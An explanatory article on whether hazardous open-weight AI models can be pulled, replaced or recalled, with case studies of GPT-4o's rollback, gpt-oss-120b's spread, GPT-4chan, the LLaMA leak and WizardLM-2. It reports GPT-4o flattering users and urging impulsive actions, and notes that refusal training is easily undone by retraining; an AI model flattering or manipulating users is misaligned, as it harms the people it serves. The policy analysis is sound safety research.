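# Withdrawing and replacing open-weight AI models found to be hazardous

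## Why a closed model can be taken back and an open one cannot

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes it as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are all open-weight models. Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, run only on servers that their developers control or authorise, and users send requests to them over the internet. Open release lets researchers examine the model itself, lets organisations use it without sending private data to anyone else, and lets people who could never afford to train a large model adapt one to their own language or trade. The drawback is that if someone discovers after release that the model is hazardous, the developer can stop distributing the files but cannot recover the copies people have already downloaded.

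One proposed response is "pulling and replacing", in which the developer takes the hazardous model down and offers a safer one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the non-technical ways of managing open-weight models, citing Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Its effectiveness depends on where copies of the hazardous model are and who controls them.

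### GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases from 2025 to explain the problem. On April 24, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model flatter its users. It also made the model more likely to validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions, as the company admitted a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

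By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything and could not decline the change. Engadget reported that every ChatGPT user was on the older model by late Tuesday.

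OpenAI's checks before launch missed the fault. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched anyway. Casper and colleagues credit external evaluation with finding the problem, while OpenAI gives more weight to two days of watching usage and reading feedback. In both accounts, the company identified the problem only after release and could still act on it.

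OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest hosting platform (a site that stores models and serves downloads). OpenAI cannot roll back those copies as it rolled back GPT-4o. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published on the day of release, warns that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm and that the company would then be unable to add protections "or to revoke access". OpenAI found no reason in its own tests to withdraw the model, so a withdrawal remains hypothetical.

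### What a download gives its holder

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Software combines them with a user's input to calculate the output, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights. OpenAI stored more than nine-tenths of them at 4.25 bits each, which reduces the model to 60.8 gibibytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop's disk. The model downloads as ordinary files. In the original format, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* folder on Hugging Face holds seven numbered weight files, the first of which is 10.5 gigabytes.

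The model needs more than a laptop to run, but it fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of one such chip, Nvidia's H100, at roughly $25,000, and anyone can rent one. The paper estimates that running Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B, even in compressed form, takes at least eight H100s, or $200,000. Cost therefore limits who can misuse the largest open models, but it gives the developer no control, because a person who buys or rents a chip does not need the developer's permission to load a model onto it.

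Someone who has a copy of OpenAI's open-weight model does not need to contact the company to keep using it. OpenAI says on its help page that it does not receive the data people send to copies they run themselves, and that the Apache 2.0 licence lets them modify the model and pass it on, including commercially. The files do not expire, so a copy on a disconnected computer will work in ten years as it does today, whatever OpenAI decides about the model.

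### How copies spread

Most copies of an open model start from its official page on a hosting platform. An early snapshot of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page on Hugging Face showed 3,626,226 downloads in the preceding month. This figure is a poor guide to how many people hold the model, because one company may download the same files each time it starts a server, and a single download can supply any number of private copies.

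Other organisations and individuals then post their own copies of the weights, called mirrors, and gpt-oss-120b soon had several. The software company Red Hat uploaded the files to its own account as Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b*. The chipmaker Nvidia put the model in its own catalogue, where NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b* entry comes with Nvidia's terms of use as well as the original licence. The makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, converted the model, and an individual with the username 66ton99 converted their version into another format. Hugging Face recorded 479 downloads of that second conversion in a month. All of these copies would remain if OpenAI deleted its own page.

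Many people use the model without having a copy of it. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the companies hosting a model, lists several hosts for gpt-oss-120b, each running it on its own servers. OpenAI does not offer the model through ChatGPT or its own programming interface, so the host controls whether these users can keep using it. Other copies are not listed on any website. Solaiman and colleagues mention USB sticks and QR codes among the ways of distributing weights, and nobody counts the copies passed on by USB stick.

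Copies also change as they spread. A derivative is a model made by altering another model's weights. The most common kinds are fine-tunes, which have had further training, and quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. An adapter is a small add-on file that works only with the original weights, and a merge blends two or more models. The early snapshot of the gpt-oss-120b page listed 62 fine-tunes, 54 quantizations, 21 adapters and 2 merges.

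Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped such family relationships across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's language model Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 all descend from just two of those eighteen, so most of the family is at least two steps removed from the original. People also use remote descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models at least two rounds of alteration away from an original account for 7% of downloads on Hugging Face. The true families are larger than these studies show, because both cover only models that people chose to upload, and Laufer and colleagues could trace only the parentage that uploaders had documented.

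### Which controls survive release

The developer of a closed model can patch it, filter its inputs and outputs, suspend the accounts of abusive users, or withdraw it. OpenAI used both a patch and a withdrawal on GPT-4o within three days. The developer of an open model can only ask the people who hold copies to take some of these steps, and cannot take the others at all.

OpenAI could publish corrected weights for gpt-oss-120b, but each holder would decide whether to install them. Nor could OpenAI make a quick fix by changing the system prompt, because whoever runs an open model writes its system prompt. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the consequences multiply when many applications are built on a few base models. A flaw in a base model passes into every application built on it, but a repair reaches only those whose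 developers choose to adopt it.

Filters are separate programs that check a user's request or the model's answer and block harmful content. A closed model's filters run on the developer's servers, where users cannot tamper with them. OpenAI supplies something similar for its open models, a pair of classifiers named gpt-oss-safeguard, but an operator can choose whether to use them to screen text against a written policy. Casper and colleagues call such external safeguards trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. Tse and colleagues still consider them useful because they prevent accidental misuse and deter people with little skill.

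Solaiman and colleagues note that a company serving a model remotely can monitor how people use it, limit their rate of requests and block them at any time. A person running gpt-oss-120b at home has no account for OpenAI to suspend. OpenAI has a form for reporting harmful output from its open models, but it cannot respond to a report by cutting off the copy that produced the output. A company that hosts the model for customers can still monitor and block them, as OpenAI does with its own customers.

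Tse and colleagues conclude that once a model's weights are public, the only safeguard still in force is the training that taught it to refuse harmful requests. They consider this safeguard fragile because a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. Anyone who removes it can upload the uncensored variant for people who lack the skill to make one.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, wrote the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the open-weight GLM models, so a company whose business includes open release has endorsed the statement that such a release cannot be reversed. If a model is found after release to pose an unacceptable risk, the framework leaves the response to "ecosystem-level" measures, meaning whatever hosting platforms, hosts and other developers can do together.

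Some users see an advantage in the developer losing control of an open model. Developers who had built products on Anthropic's Fable 5 told The Information in 2026 that they lost access to it soon after its release. The US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw it and one other model that June, and interest in open models rose as a result. The control that let OpenAI correct GPT-4o within days also lets a company remove a model that customers rely on, whether by choice or under government pressure.

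### Pulling, replacing and recall

Discussions of withdrawal often conflate three actions with different aims and very different chances of success. Pulling a model means ending downloads from sites the developer or a host controls. Replacing it means offering a safer successor so that users abandon the old one. Recalling it means getting the copies people already hold deleted, returned or disabled. These distinctions did not matter when OpenAI removed one version of GPT-4o and put another in its place, because there were no outside copies to recall.

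If OpenAI found gpt-oss-120b to be hazardous, it could delete its Hugging Face page for the model within minutes and ask Red Hat, Nvidia and the other hosts to take down their mirrors. They could refuse, because the licence permits redistribution, but large companies would have little reason to keep serving a model that its maker had disowned. Hugging Face could remove the remaining uploads on its own authority. Hosting platforms can make a model hard to find, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated ones can still get the model from anyone who has stored or reposted it.

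Replacement could succeed too, perhaps faster than one would expect from the download figures. People who use gpt-oss-120b through a hosting company would move to a successor as soon as their host switched, so a few dozen hosts might move a large share of users. People who had fine-tuned the old model would be slowest to move, because they would have to repeat the training and testing on the new one. But a successor would attract only people who want a good general-purpose model. Anyone who wants the particular ability that made the old one dangerous would have no reason to switch.

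A recall would fail because OpenAI has no list of the people who hold the weights, and the platforms' records stop at the first download. A car maker can recall a faulty car because each car is a single object with a registered owner, but a holder of weights can copy them before deleting them, and an outsider has no way to check that the last copy is gone. Recall is even harder across borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of released weights as spreading "internationally and irreversibly", and treats tools for tracing harmful models already in circulation as a research priority.

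### What "hazardous" can mean

Most open models will never need to be withdrawn or replaced. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data, for example, was a small program that detects explicit images. When a model is hazardous, the type of hazard affects which response is worth attempting.

Some models are hazardous because they are too capable in a dangerous field. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI retrained it as an attacker might and found that it did not reach the company's "High" threshold for helping with biological and chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. OpenAI also found that on most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to the retrained version. This matters for withdrawal as well as release, because withdrawing a model achieves little when an equally capable one is easy to download. A reassuring test result can also become outdated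 as people find better ways to retrain the model or connect it to new tools.

In other cases, the model's abilities are ordinary but its safeguards are missing or weak. Replacement is most likely to work in these cases, because a successor can do everything legitimate users want and refuse harmful requests. GPT-4o's flattery is closest to this group, although the problem was more in how it spoke to users than in a failure to refuse.

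A model may also be tainted by its training data, for instance if the developer collected images of child sexual abuse along with millions of lawful ones. A patch may not fix such a model. Casper and colleagues report that it is hard to remove knowledge a model has learned, so the developer may have to train a replacement from scratch on cleaned data.

Finally, some people make models for abuse. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned text models specifically for malicious tasks. Users who chose a model because it was unsafe won't want a safer successor, and the person who uploaded it is unlikely to take it down, so removing it falls to the host.

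## What Seger and the UK AI Security Institute say about pulling and replacing

Casper and colleagues cite two works for pulling and replacing, a 2024 report by Seger and a 2025 post by UK AISI. Both cover it as one measure among many.

### The UK AISI post

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published on August 29, 2025, is a short survey of ways to limit the dangers of open models. It has three sentences on pulling and replacing. The institute says that a system released with open weights "cannot be rolled back", but that halting downloads can still slow its spread, and that developers can make a harmful system obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer version.

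The institute gives no example of a developer doing this and no estimate of how large either effect would be. Its claims are modest, though, and do not cover recall. It also assumes that the developer pulls the old system before offering the new one in its place.

Pulling and replacing is one of eleven techniques in the survey. The institute classes it as a "procedural" strategy, along with audits, documentation, staged release, checks on who the users are, and not releasing high-risk systems with open weights. It is the only one of these six that requires the weights to be public already.

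The institute's comparison of the techniques is based on its own safeguards researchers' best guesses. It counts training data curation and full-access audits among the most important. Curation keeps material on harmful topics out of the data a model learns from, though the UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that further training may remove this protection from protein models. In a full-access audit, examiners receive the model's weights and retrain it for harm to find out the worst that a future holder could do with it. Both measures are most useful before release, when a developer who learns from an audit that a model is dangerous can still keep it closed. After release, the developer can only pull the model, replace it, and hope that most people cooperate.

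The UK AI Security Institute also warns in the post that anyone can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with a few dozen examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best resistance outside testers have confirmed is to several hundred steps of hostile retraining, but they add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If the "safer version" is also an open-weight model, and is safer only because it has learned to refuse harmful requests, then it is safer only for people who don't modify it. A developer could avoid this by offering a closed successor, but would probably lose the users who chose an open model for privacy or independence.

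### Seger's arguments in 2023 and 2024

Seger first wrote about the problem as a reason not to release some models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) concludes that some models likely to appear in the near future will be too risky to open-source, at least initially. The paper considers general-purpose models that perform a broad range of mental tasks at least as well as people do. Seger led the work as a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to an interview by Filan (2023).

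A large part of Seger and colleagues' argument is that an open release has no "undo" function and that nothing ensures users adopt a later patch or version.

They contrast this with ordinary open-source software, where publishing the code has generally helped defenders more than attackers. They expect the balance to shift towards attackers as models become more capable. Finding a model's weaknesses takes a lot of time and money, and the fixes are often neither obvious nor easy to apply. A replacement is in effect a very large fix, so these difficulties apply to it too.

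The emphasis had shifted by August 2024, when Demos and the software organisation Mozilla published Seger's *Open horizons*. The report looked at what evidence developers should collect before deciding to release a model, and how to reduce the risks of openness where they exist. It drew on an expert workshop held that June, according to *Open Horizons*, a post by OpenMined, a non-profit that took part.

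Casper and colleagues also cite *Open horizons* for the observation that no longer serving a model can make it much less accessible. This is more plausible for people who rely on a hosting company than for those with a suitable computer and a link to a mirror.

The 2023 paper is compatible with the option Seger listed a year later, though a reader could take it as an argument against that option. According to the paper, developers should not count on correcting a dangerous model after release. Pulling and replacing is a response to a model that is already out. The two would conflict only if a developer used the possibility of withdrawal as a reason to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

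### What Partnership on AI asks of developers and hosts

UK AISI does not discuss who should decide that a model must be withdrawn, or on what grounds. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, had examined this in more detail in 2024. It held a workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub that April, and *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, sets out fifteen measures that came from it.

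One of the fifteen is a decommissioning policy. Developers and hosting platforms should each have criteria for when to stop hosting a model, or when to change its licence to limit or prohibit further use. Srikumar and colleagues give developers and platforms the main responsibility, and people who adapt models a secondary role. They say the purpose is to be able to "recall" a model, but the steps they list amount to pulling it and changing its terms. They acknowledge that a developer cannot in practice decommission systems that others have built from its weights.

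The advice to platforms is a useful addition because a developer may be unwilling to act or may no longer exist. Agreeing the criteria in advance also helps, because a company that has just launched a popular model has a strong incentive to decide that a problem is not serious enough for withdrawal. That is harder to do if the company has already written down what counts as serious enough.

Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge that a platform has little enforcement power. Its penalties depend on user accounts, so they work better against people who upload models than against people who download them. A platform can suspend an account that keeps posting mirrors of a withdrawn model, but a suspension does not affect someone who downloaded the model without logging in.

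The platform also has to hear about the hazard. Srikumar and colleagues recommend channels through which outsiders can report incidents to developers, platforms and application builders, and note that these work only if people know about them and are willing to use them. OpenAI caught GPT-4o's flattery within days partly because it could see how people were using the model. The developer of an open model sees much less of how it is used, so it is likely to take longer to decide to pull the model, and by then more copies will be in circulation.

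The decommissioning measure in the Partnership on AI guidance does not include replacing the model with a safer one. This may be why Casper and colleagues do not cite the guidance for pulling and replacing, though they cite it for many other measures.

### Why Casper and colleagues left it out of scope

Casper and colleagues list pulling and replacing as one of six nontechnical approaches. They set all six aside because they count something as a technical safeguard only if it "uses methods from machine learning research". Deleting a download page and persuading people to switch do not use such methods.

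The paper excludes withdrawal without judging that it fails. Its authors say that the excluded strategies may still be crucial, and that their focus on technical measures does not imply that these are the most useful or important. Seger is one of the 22 authors, and four others list UK AISI as an affiliation, so people from both of the organisations behind the idea helped to write the paper.

Because of this exclusion, none of the paper's sixteen open problems for researchers is about how quickly people stop using a withdrawn model or how many would-be downloaders go to a mirror instead. The authors also checked what the developers of ten widely downloaded model families had reported about safety, but they looked only for the technical measures, so their results do not show whether any of the developers had a plan for withdrawing a model.

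The line between technical and nontechnical work is also less clear than it looks in the list. To find renamed copies of a withdrawn model, a platform needs ways to trace whether one model was derived from another, which Casper and colleagues treat as a technical problem. Building a successor that people cannot easily retrain for harm is another technical problem. The nontechnical part is mostly deciding to withdraw the model and getting hosts and users to cooperate.

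### A worked example

UK AISI gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones to show how the two effects would work and differ. Suppose 100,000 copies of a model are in use. Each day, people start using 1,000 new copies, 900 from the official page and 100 from mirrors, and stop using 1% of the copies already in use. At first that 1% is 1,000 copies, so the total stays steady.

In general, if people start using *d* new copies a day and abandon a fraction *a* of those in use, the number in use moves towards *d*/*a*. Starting from N₀ copies, the number in use after *t* days is

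N(t) = d/a + (N₀ − d/a) × e^(−at)

where e is about 2.718. The gap between the present level and the final one shrinks by the same proportion each day.

Now the developer pulls the model from its official page, and a third of the people who would have downloaded it there go to a mirror instead. This adds 300 copies a day to the mirrors' original 100, for a total of 400. The number of copies in use falls slowly towards 40,000 (400 divided by 0.01), with about 84,400 still in use after 30 days.

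If the developer also offers a successor good enough to double the abandonment rate to 2% a day, use falls towards 20,000 and is about 63,900 after 30 days. (Calculating in daily steps instead of continuously gives 63,600.) The table also shows the case in which the developer offers the successor but leaves the old page open.

| What the developer does | New copies per day | Abandoned per day | In use after 30 days | Level that use approaches |
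|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pulls the model | 400 | 1% | 84,400 | 40,000 |
| Offers a successor only | 1,000 | 2% | 77,400 | 50,000 |
| Pulls and replaces | 400 | 2% | 63,900 | 20,000 |

On these numbers, releasing a successor reduces use of the hazardous model more in the first month than withdrawing it does, because a successor affects the 100,000 copies already in use while a withdrawal affects only new ones. Withdrawal alone overtakes replacement alone after about 161 days. Doing both cuts use to half its original level in 49 days, compared with 179 days for a developer that withdraws the model and has nothing to offer in its place.

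The result depends heavily on how many of the displaced downloaders find a mirror. Pulling alone would eventually bring use down to 10,000 copies if none of them did, and would achieve nothing if all of them did. How the developer announces the withdrawal could also matter. If the news prompted 10,000 extra people to download and start using the model before the page closed, about 91,900 copies would be in use after a month of pulling alone, which would cancel nearly half of the improvement.

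The example covers only copies in use, not all the copies people hold. Someone who stops using a model may keep the files on a disk and run it again a year later. Pulling prevents 18,000 downloads in the first 30 days, but another 12,000 still happen through mirrors. UK AISI's word "slow" is right in this sense, because the number of copies people have obtained keeps rising even as use falls.

Nobody can estimate the real values with much confidence, and the share of users who would look for a mirror probably depends on the model. The abandonment rate also includes people who would have left anyway for a competitor's newer model, and a developer should not credit its successor model with those departures.

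### Who switches, and who has no reason to

The example's most serious weakness is that it treats all users alike. Seger and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that malicious users who exploit a model's weaknesses have an incentive not to adopt safety improvements, so a successor mainly attracts people who meant no harm with the old model.

Suppose that people who want the hazardous ability hold 2,000 of the 100,000 copies and download 20 of the 1,000 new ones each day. When the official page closes, they all find a mirror. None of them wants the successor, so they keep abandoning copies at the old rate of 1% a day, and their total stays at 2,000. If the mirrors still supply 400 copies a day in total, everyone else's use falls from 98,000 copies towards 19,000. Total use drops by 79%, but deliberate misuse doesn't fall at all, and a developer that tracked only the total would think the withdrawal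 had gone very well.

There is some evidence of demand for unsafe models. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Casper said there were 7,000 open-weight models with deliberately removed safeguards. This is a count of models, not people, and someone may want an unrestricted model for fiction or security research. But it shows that many people will go to some trouble to undo a developer's safety work, and they would presumably do the same to find a mirror of a withdrawn model.

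The reply to this objection is that people other than deliberate, capable attackers also cause harm. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish intentional misuse from reckless use, which results from misguided or uninformed actions. They want product-safety policies to deal with reckless use as well, and suggest that intentional misuse may call for different measures, such as biosecurity protocols. A small company that builds a medical chatbot on a model with a dangerous flaw is not trying to hurt anyone, so it has good reason to switch if the developer withdraws the model, explains why and offers a better one.

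Like Tse and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute defends removable filters as a help against accidents and unskilled abusers. The same reasoning applies fairly well to withdrawal in the case of accidents, since people who cause harm by accident have no wish to keep the flaw.

It applies less well to people who mean harm but have little skill. Some of them will download whatever the official page offers, and if that is the successor, they will get a model that refuses their harmful requests. But they do not need to know how to remove a safeguard if someone else has already uploaded a version without it. For this group, the benefit of pulling a model depends on whether platforms also take down mirrors and uncensored variants, which the developer cannot do alone.

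The weight of the objection therefore depends on how the harm is distributed among users. If a model gives bad medical advice to everyone who asks, cutting its use by four-fifths should prevent about four-fifths of the harm. But the same cut may prevent no harm if the danger is that one competent group will use the model to help make a weapon.

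## GPT-4chan, LLaMA and WizardLM-2: takedowns by a host, an owner and a developer

UK AISI gave no example of anyone withdrawing a model, but companies had already tried several times. Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in 2022, Meta pursued leaked copies of LLaMA in 2023, and a Microsoft team deleted WizardLM-2 in 2024. Copies of all three models survived these attempts.

### GPT-4chan

GPT-4chan was a language model that imitated the users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist and antisemitic posts are common. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made it by further training GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of the platforms that host AI models, reports that he used a published collection of more than 130 million posts from the board.

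Kilcher then let bots running the model post on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. The hazard was that other people could now do the same elsewhere with a model already tuned for abuse. One user gave the model four harmless tweets to continue. It answered one with a racial slur and turned another, about climate change, into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

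Kilcher published his video about the project on June 3, 2022, and put the model on Hugging Face. Three days later the platform's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied to a complaint from KCramer in *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's page. Delangue called the bot experiment inappropriate but said the model could stay if Kilcher warned people clearly about its problems and the page's demo was switched off. He thought the model could help researchers study a part of the web that already ends up in training data.

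Other users replied that the demo was less dangerous than a downloaded copy, which could produce any number of answers rather than one at a time. Hugging Face rushed out a feature for restricting who could download a model, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled downloads altogether. It had disabled them by June 10, a week after release, according to date codes in the links to the discussion.

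Posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher asked what he could do to get the model back. Staff explained that they had weighed open research against the spread of racism, sexism and similar content that directly hurts people. They had tried to agree on changes with him but ran out of time. Around June 15 they made the block indefinite because they could find no licence or access control that would restrict the model to research. Kilcher had contacted them a few weeks before the release, and they regretted not asking him to wait.

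Kilcher and Delangue both pointed out that GPT-4chan beat GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This was a weaker argument for keeping the model available than it seemed, because all the models compared did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the test, as The Gradient notes. A model could gain a few points there by losing some of what it had learned.

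Hugging Face blocked access to the weights but left the page and its discussion up. It told Kilcher not to link to other copies and to delete the checksums, short codes people could use to verify copies found elsewhere. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and volunteers had put copies on the Internet Archive and on file-sharing networks. According to the *GPT-4chan* page in the documentation for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running models, Hugging Face no longer had the model and users would have to get it elsewhere.

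Years later, v2ray's *GPT4chan Series Release* announced two new models trained on 4chan posts and hosted on Hugging Face. The training data left out /pol/. v2ray said the reason for making them was that nobody had made a serious attempt for a long time after the original. The block, public criticism of Kilcher or a lack of interest may have contributed to that gap.

### LLaMA

Meta's LLaMA was a family of general-purpose language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. It outperformed GPT-3, then available only through OpenAI, on each of 20 tasks, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Because LLaMA was so capable, people worried about what strangers might do with it, and The Verge reported predictions of personalised spam and phishing.

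Meta began offering LLaMA on February 24, 2023, under a noncommercial licence, to researchers it approved case by case. On March 3, someone posted a link to the whole package on 4chan. According to CyberScoop, copies spread so openly that one person proposed on Meta's own GitHub page that the link be added there.

As the model's owner, Meta sent copyright notices to the sites where copies appeared. Hugging Face lists one dated March 6, three days after the leak, and an agent for Meta wrote to GitHub on March 20. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asserts that Meta owns the rights in LLaMA and that nobody may distribute it without written permission, but does not mention spam or safety.

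Such notices work because, under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host is not liable for copyright infringement by its users if it takes material down when the owner complains. Without this protection, a single claim can cost up to $150,000 in damages, according to GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*. A host that receives a valid notice can therefore remove the material without finding out whether the owner would win in court.

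The uploader can object by sending a counter-notice. Under its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court. But the uploader has to give a real name and accept the risk of a lawsuit, which may deter someone who has posted a leaked model.

It is debatable whether Meta or anyone else holds copyright in LLaMA's weights, because automated training produced them, largely from text that other people wrote. A Business Insider report, summarised in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, contrasted Meta's use of copyright to protect LLaMA with its arguments against applying copyright law to everyone else. A takedown notice can succeed without resolving the copyright question if nobody contests it.

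On March 21, 18 days after the leak, GitHub acted on a takedown notice from Meta's agent. The notice named one repository, llama-dl, which helped people download the weights. The agent also stated that all or most of the repository's forks, which are copies made by other GitHub users, infringed in the same way. Because the network had more than a hundred repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them.

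Hugging Face handled Meta's notice publicly, posting a warning on a page Meta had complained about and inviting both sides to respond there. In Hugging Face's thread, *Legal issue(s)*, the uploader denied intending to infringe and suggested that Meta look at two other copies on the same site.

Some copies stayed online. Huggyllama's *llama-7b* page offers the weights of the smallest LLaMA model, although it states that they are only for people whom Meta has already approved. The page recorded 193,615 downloads in a month in early 2025 and still had 189,033 in a month in mid-2026. Meta seems to have stopped asking for removals, because Hugging Face's published list, which runs to July 2024, contains only that one notice from the company.

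Takedown notices could not stop the file sharing. The link on 4chan was for BitTorrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another's computers. A website can delete the link, but it does not hold the file, and anyone can post the link elsewhere. Meta would have had to find and pursue each person sharing the weights, in whatever country they lived. Gorwa and Veale describe a newer marketplace, Shoggoth, whose makers chose the same kind of technology so that nobody could moderate it.

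In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to people who registered and accepted its licence. After that there was little point in tracking down copies of the original LLaMA, because Meta was distributing its successor far more widely.

### WizardLM-2

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because nobody at the company had checked it before release, though no one had found anything wrong with it. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication and to test, for example, whether it will produce violent or disturbing content. This account comes from an employee quoted by The Information, in an excerpt in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

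The developers worked at Microsoft Research Asia. They published two models on Hugging Face, a small one and a large one called 8x22B, and promised a third within days. In their own evaluation, the large model came close to GPT-4. The date code in the team's Twitter announcement puts the release on Monday, April 15, 2024. The hosting company OctoAI also recalled a Monday release, but The Information reported that it was on a Tuesday.

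The team deleted the weights within hours. When a user asked where the weights had gone, the team apologised from its WizardLM account for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which it said was a new step for it. It promised to finish the test quickly and release the model again as soon as possible. The announcement on its blog also disappeared.

Several people who had already downloaded the WizardLM-2 models re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. One copy, *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*, is under the name amazingvince. They were allowed to do this because the team had published both models under Apache 2.0, the same licence as gpt-oss-120b.

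OctoAI kept offering the larger model, WizardLM-2 8x22B, after its developer withdrew it. OctoAI labelled the model experimental, gave it a different name, and ran its own toxicity test, which it reported in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Novita AI was still selling access to the model in October 2025, a year and a half after the withdrawal, on a page titled *microsoft/wizardlm-2-8x22b*.

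The official version does not seem to have returned. The team's posts up to April 2025 include a new paper that mentions WizardLM-2, but no re-release. The most recently updated model on the WizardLM Team's Hugging Face page was a coding model last changed in January 2024, three months before WizardLM-2 came out. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, and no official test result seems to have appeared. The developer never told people who had kept a copy whether they had a reason to delete it.

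### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Gorwa and Veale explain why moderators can't judge a model well by examining it and comparing it with a rule, as they can with a photograph or a comment.

A model can contain material that nobody can see by opening the file. GPT-J, on which Kilcher built GPT-4chan, can repeat at least 1% of its training data word for word. A model can also produce material that was not in its training data, such as a profile of a private person assembled from facts scattered over many websites. The host usually has no access to the training data, so it may learn of the problem only after people have begun using the model.

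The same model can serve a researcher building a hate-speech detector or someone running a harassment campaign. A platform could judge a model by what its maker intended, what people have done with it, or what they might do with it. Intentions are the easiest to establish because they are often clear from the model's title and documentation. Finding actual misuse requires monitoring how people use the model outside the platform, and predicting possible misuse takes expertise that a small company may lack.

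Hugging Face went from keeping GPT-4chan to blocking it within four days, although by these standards the case should have been easy. The model's maker had described it as "the most horrible model on the internet" and had demonstrated the misuse himself. Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, but its terms of service from May 2021 let it remove anything it had concerns about. Its August 2022 policy had clear guidelines for comments but none for models. The company did not publish grounds for restricting both until June 2023, when it also committed to considering where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

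A host would have found it much harder to judge whether WizardLM-2 was dangerous. Its documentation described an ordinary assistant, there were no reports of misuse, and its developers had skipped the test that might have revealed a danger. With LLaMA, hosts could avoid that judgment. GitHub only had to decide whether Meta's takedown notice was in order.

These procedures are convenient, but they can also remove things that are not hazardous. In 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a tool for saving online videos, after a complaint from the recording industry, and restored it after a public outcry and legal advice. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently made Xi Jinping sing, saying that the licence of the underlying software forbade political use. Gorwa and Veale point out that many countries would treat such a model as legitimate satire.

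The study finds that platforms mostly prefer restricting access to a model over deleting it. They switch off demos, require an account, or ask users to accept terms and leave contact details. These steps deter casual users and preserve access for researchers, but they also warn everyone else that the model may be removed. After the image-model site Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case the site removed them. GPT-4chan went through three rounds of restrictions in a week, during which anyone who expected a ban could save a copy. A host that thinks it may block a model would do better to suspend downloads before discussing the conditions, as several users urged Hugging Face to do.

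### Speed and authority

| Model | Who acted | Basis for acting | How quickly | Where copies remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Hugging Face, the host | Its terms of service | Downloads blocked within a week of release | Internet Archive, BitTorrent |
| LLaMA | Meta, the owner | Copyright | First listed notice 3 days after the leak; GitHub acted after 18 days | BitTorrent, Hugging Face |
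| WizardLM-2 | The Microsoft team that developed it | Control of its own pages | Within hours of release | Hugging Face, GitHub, hosting companies |

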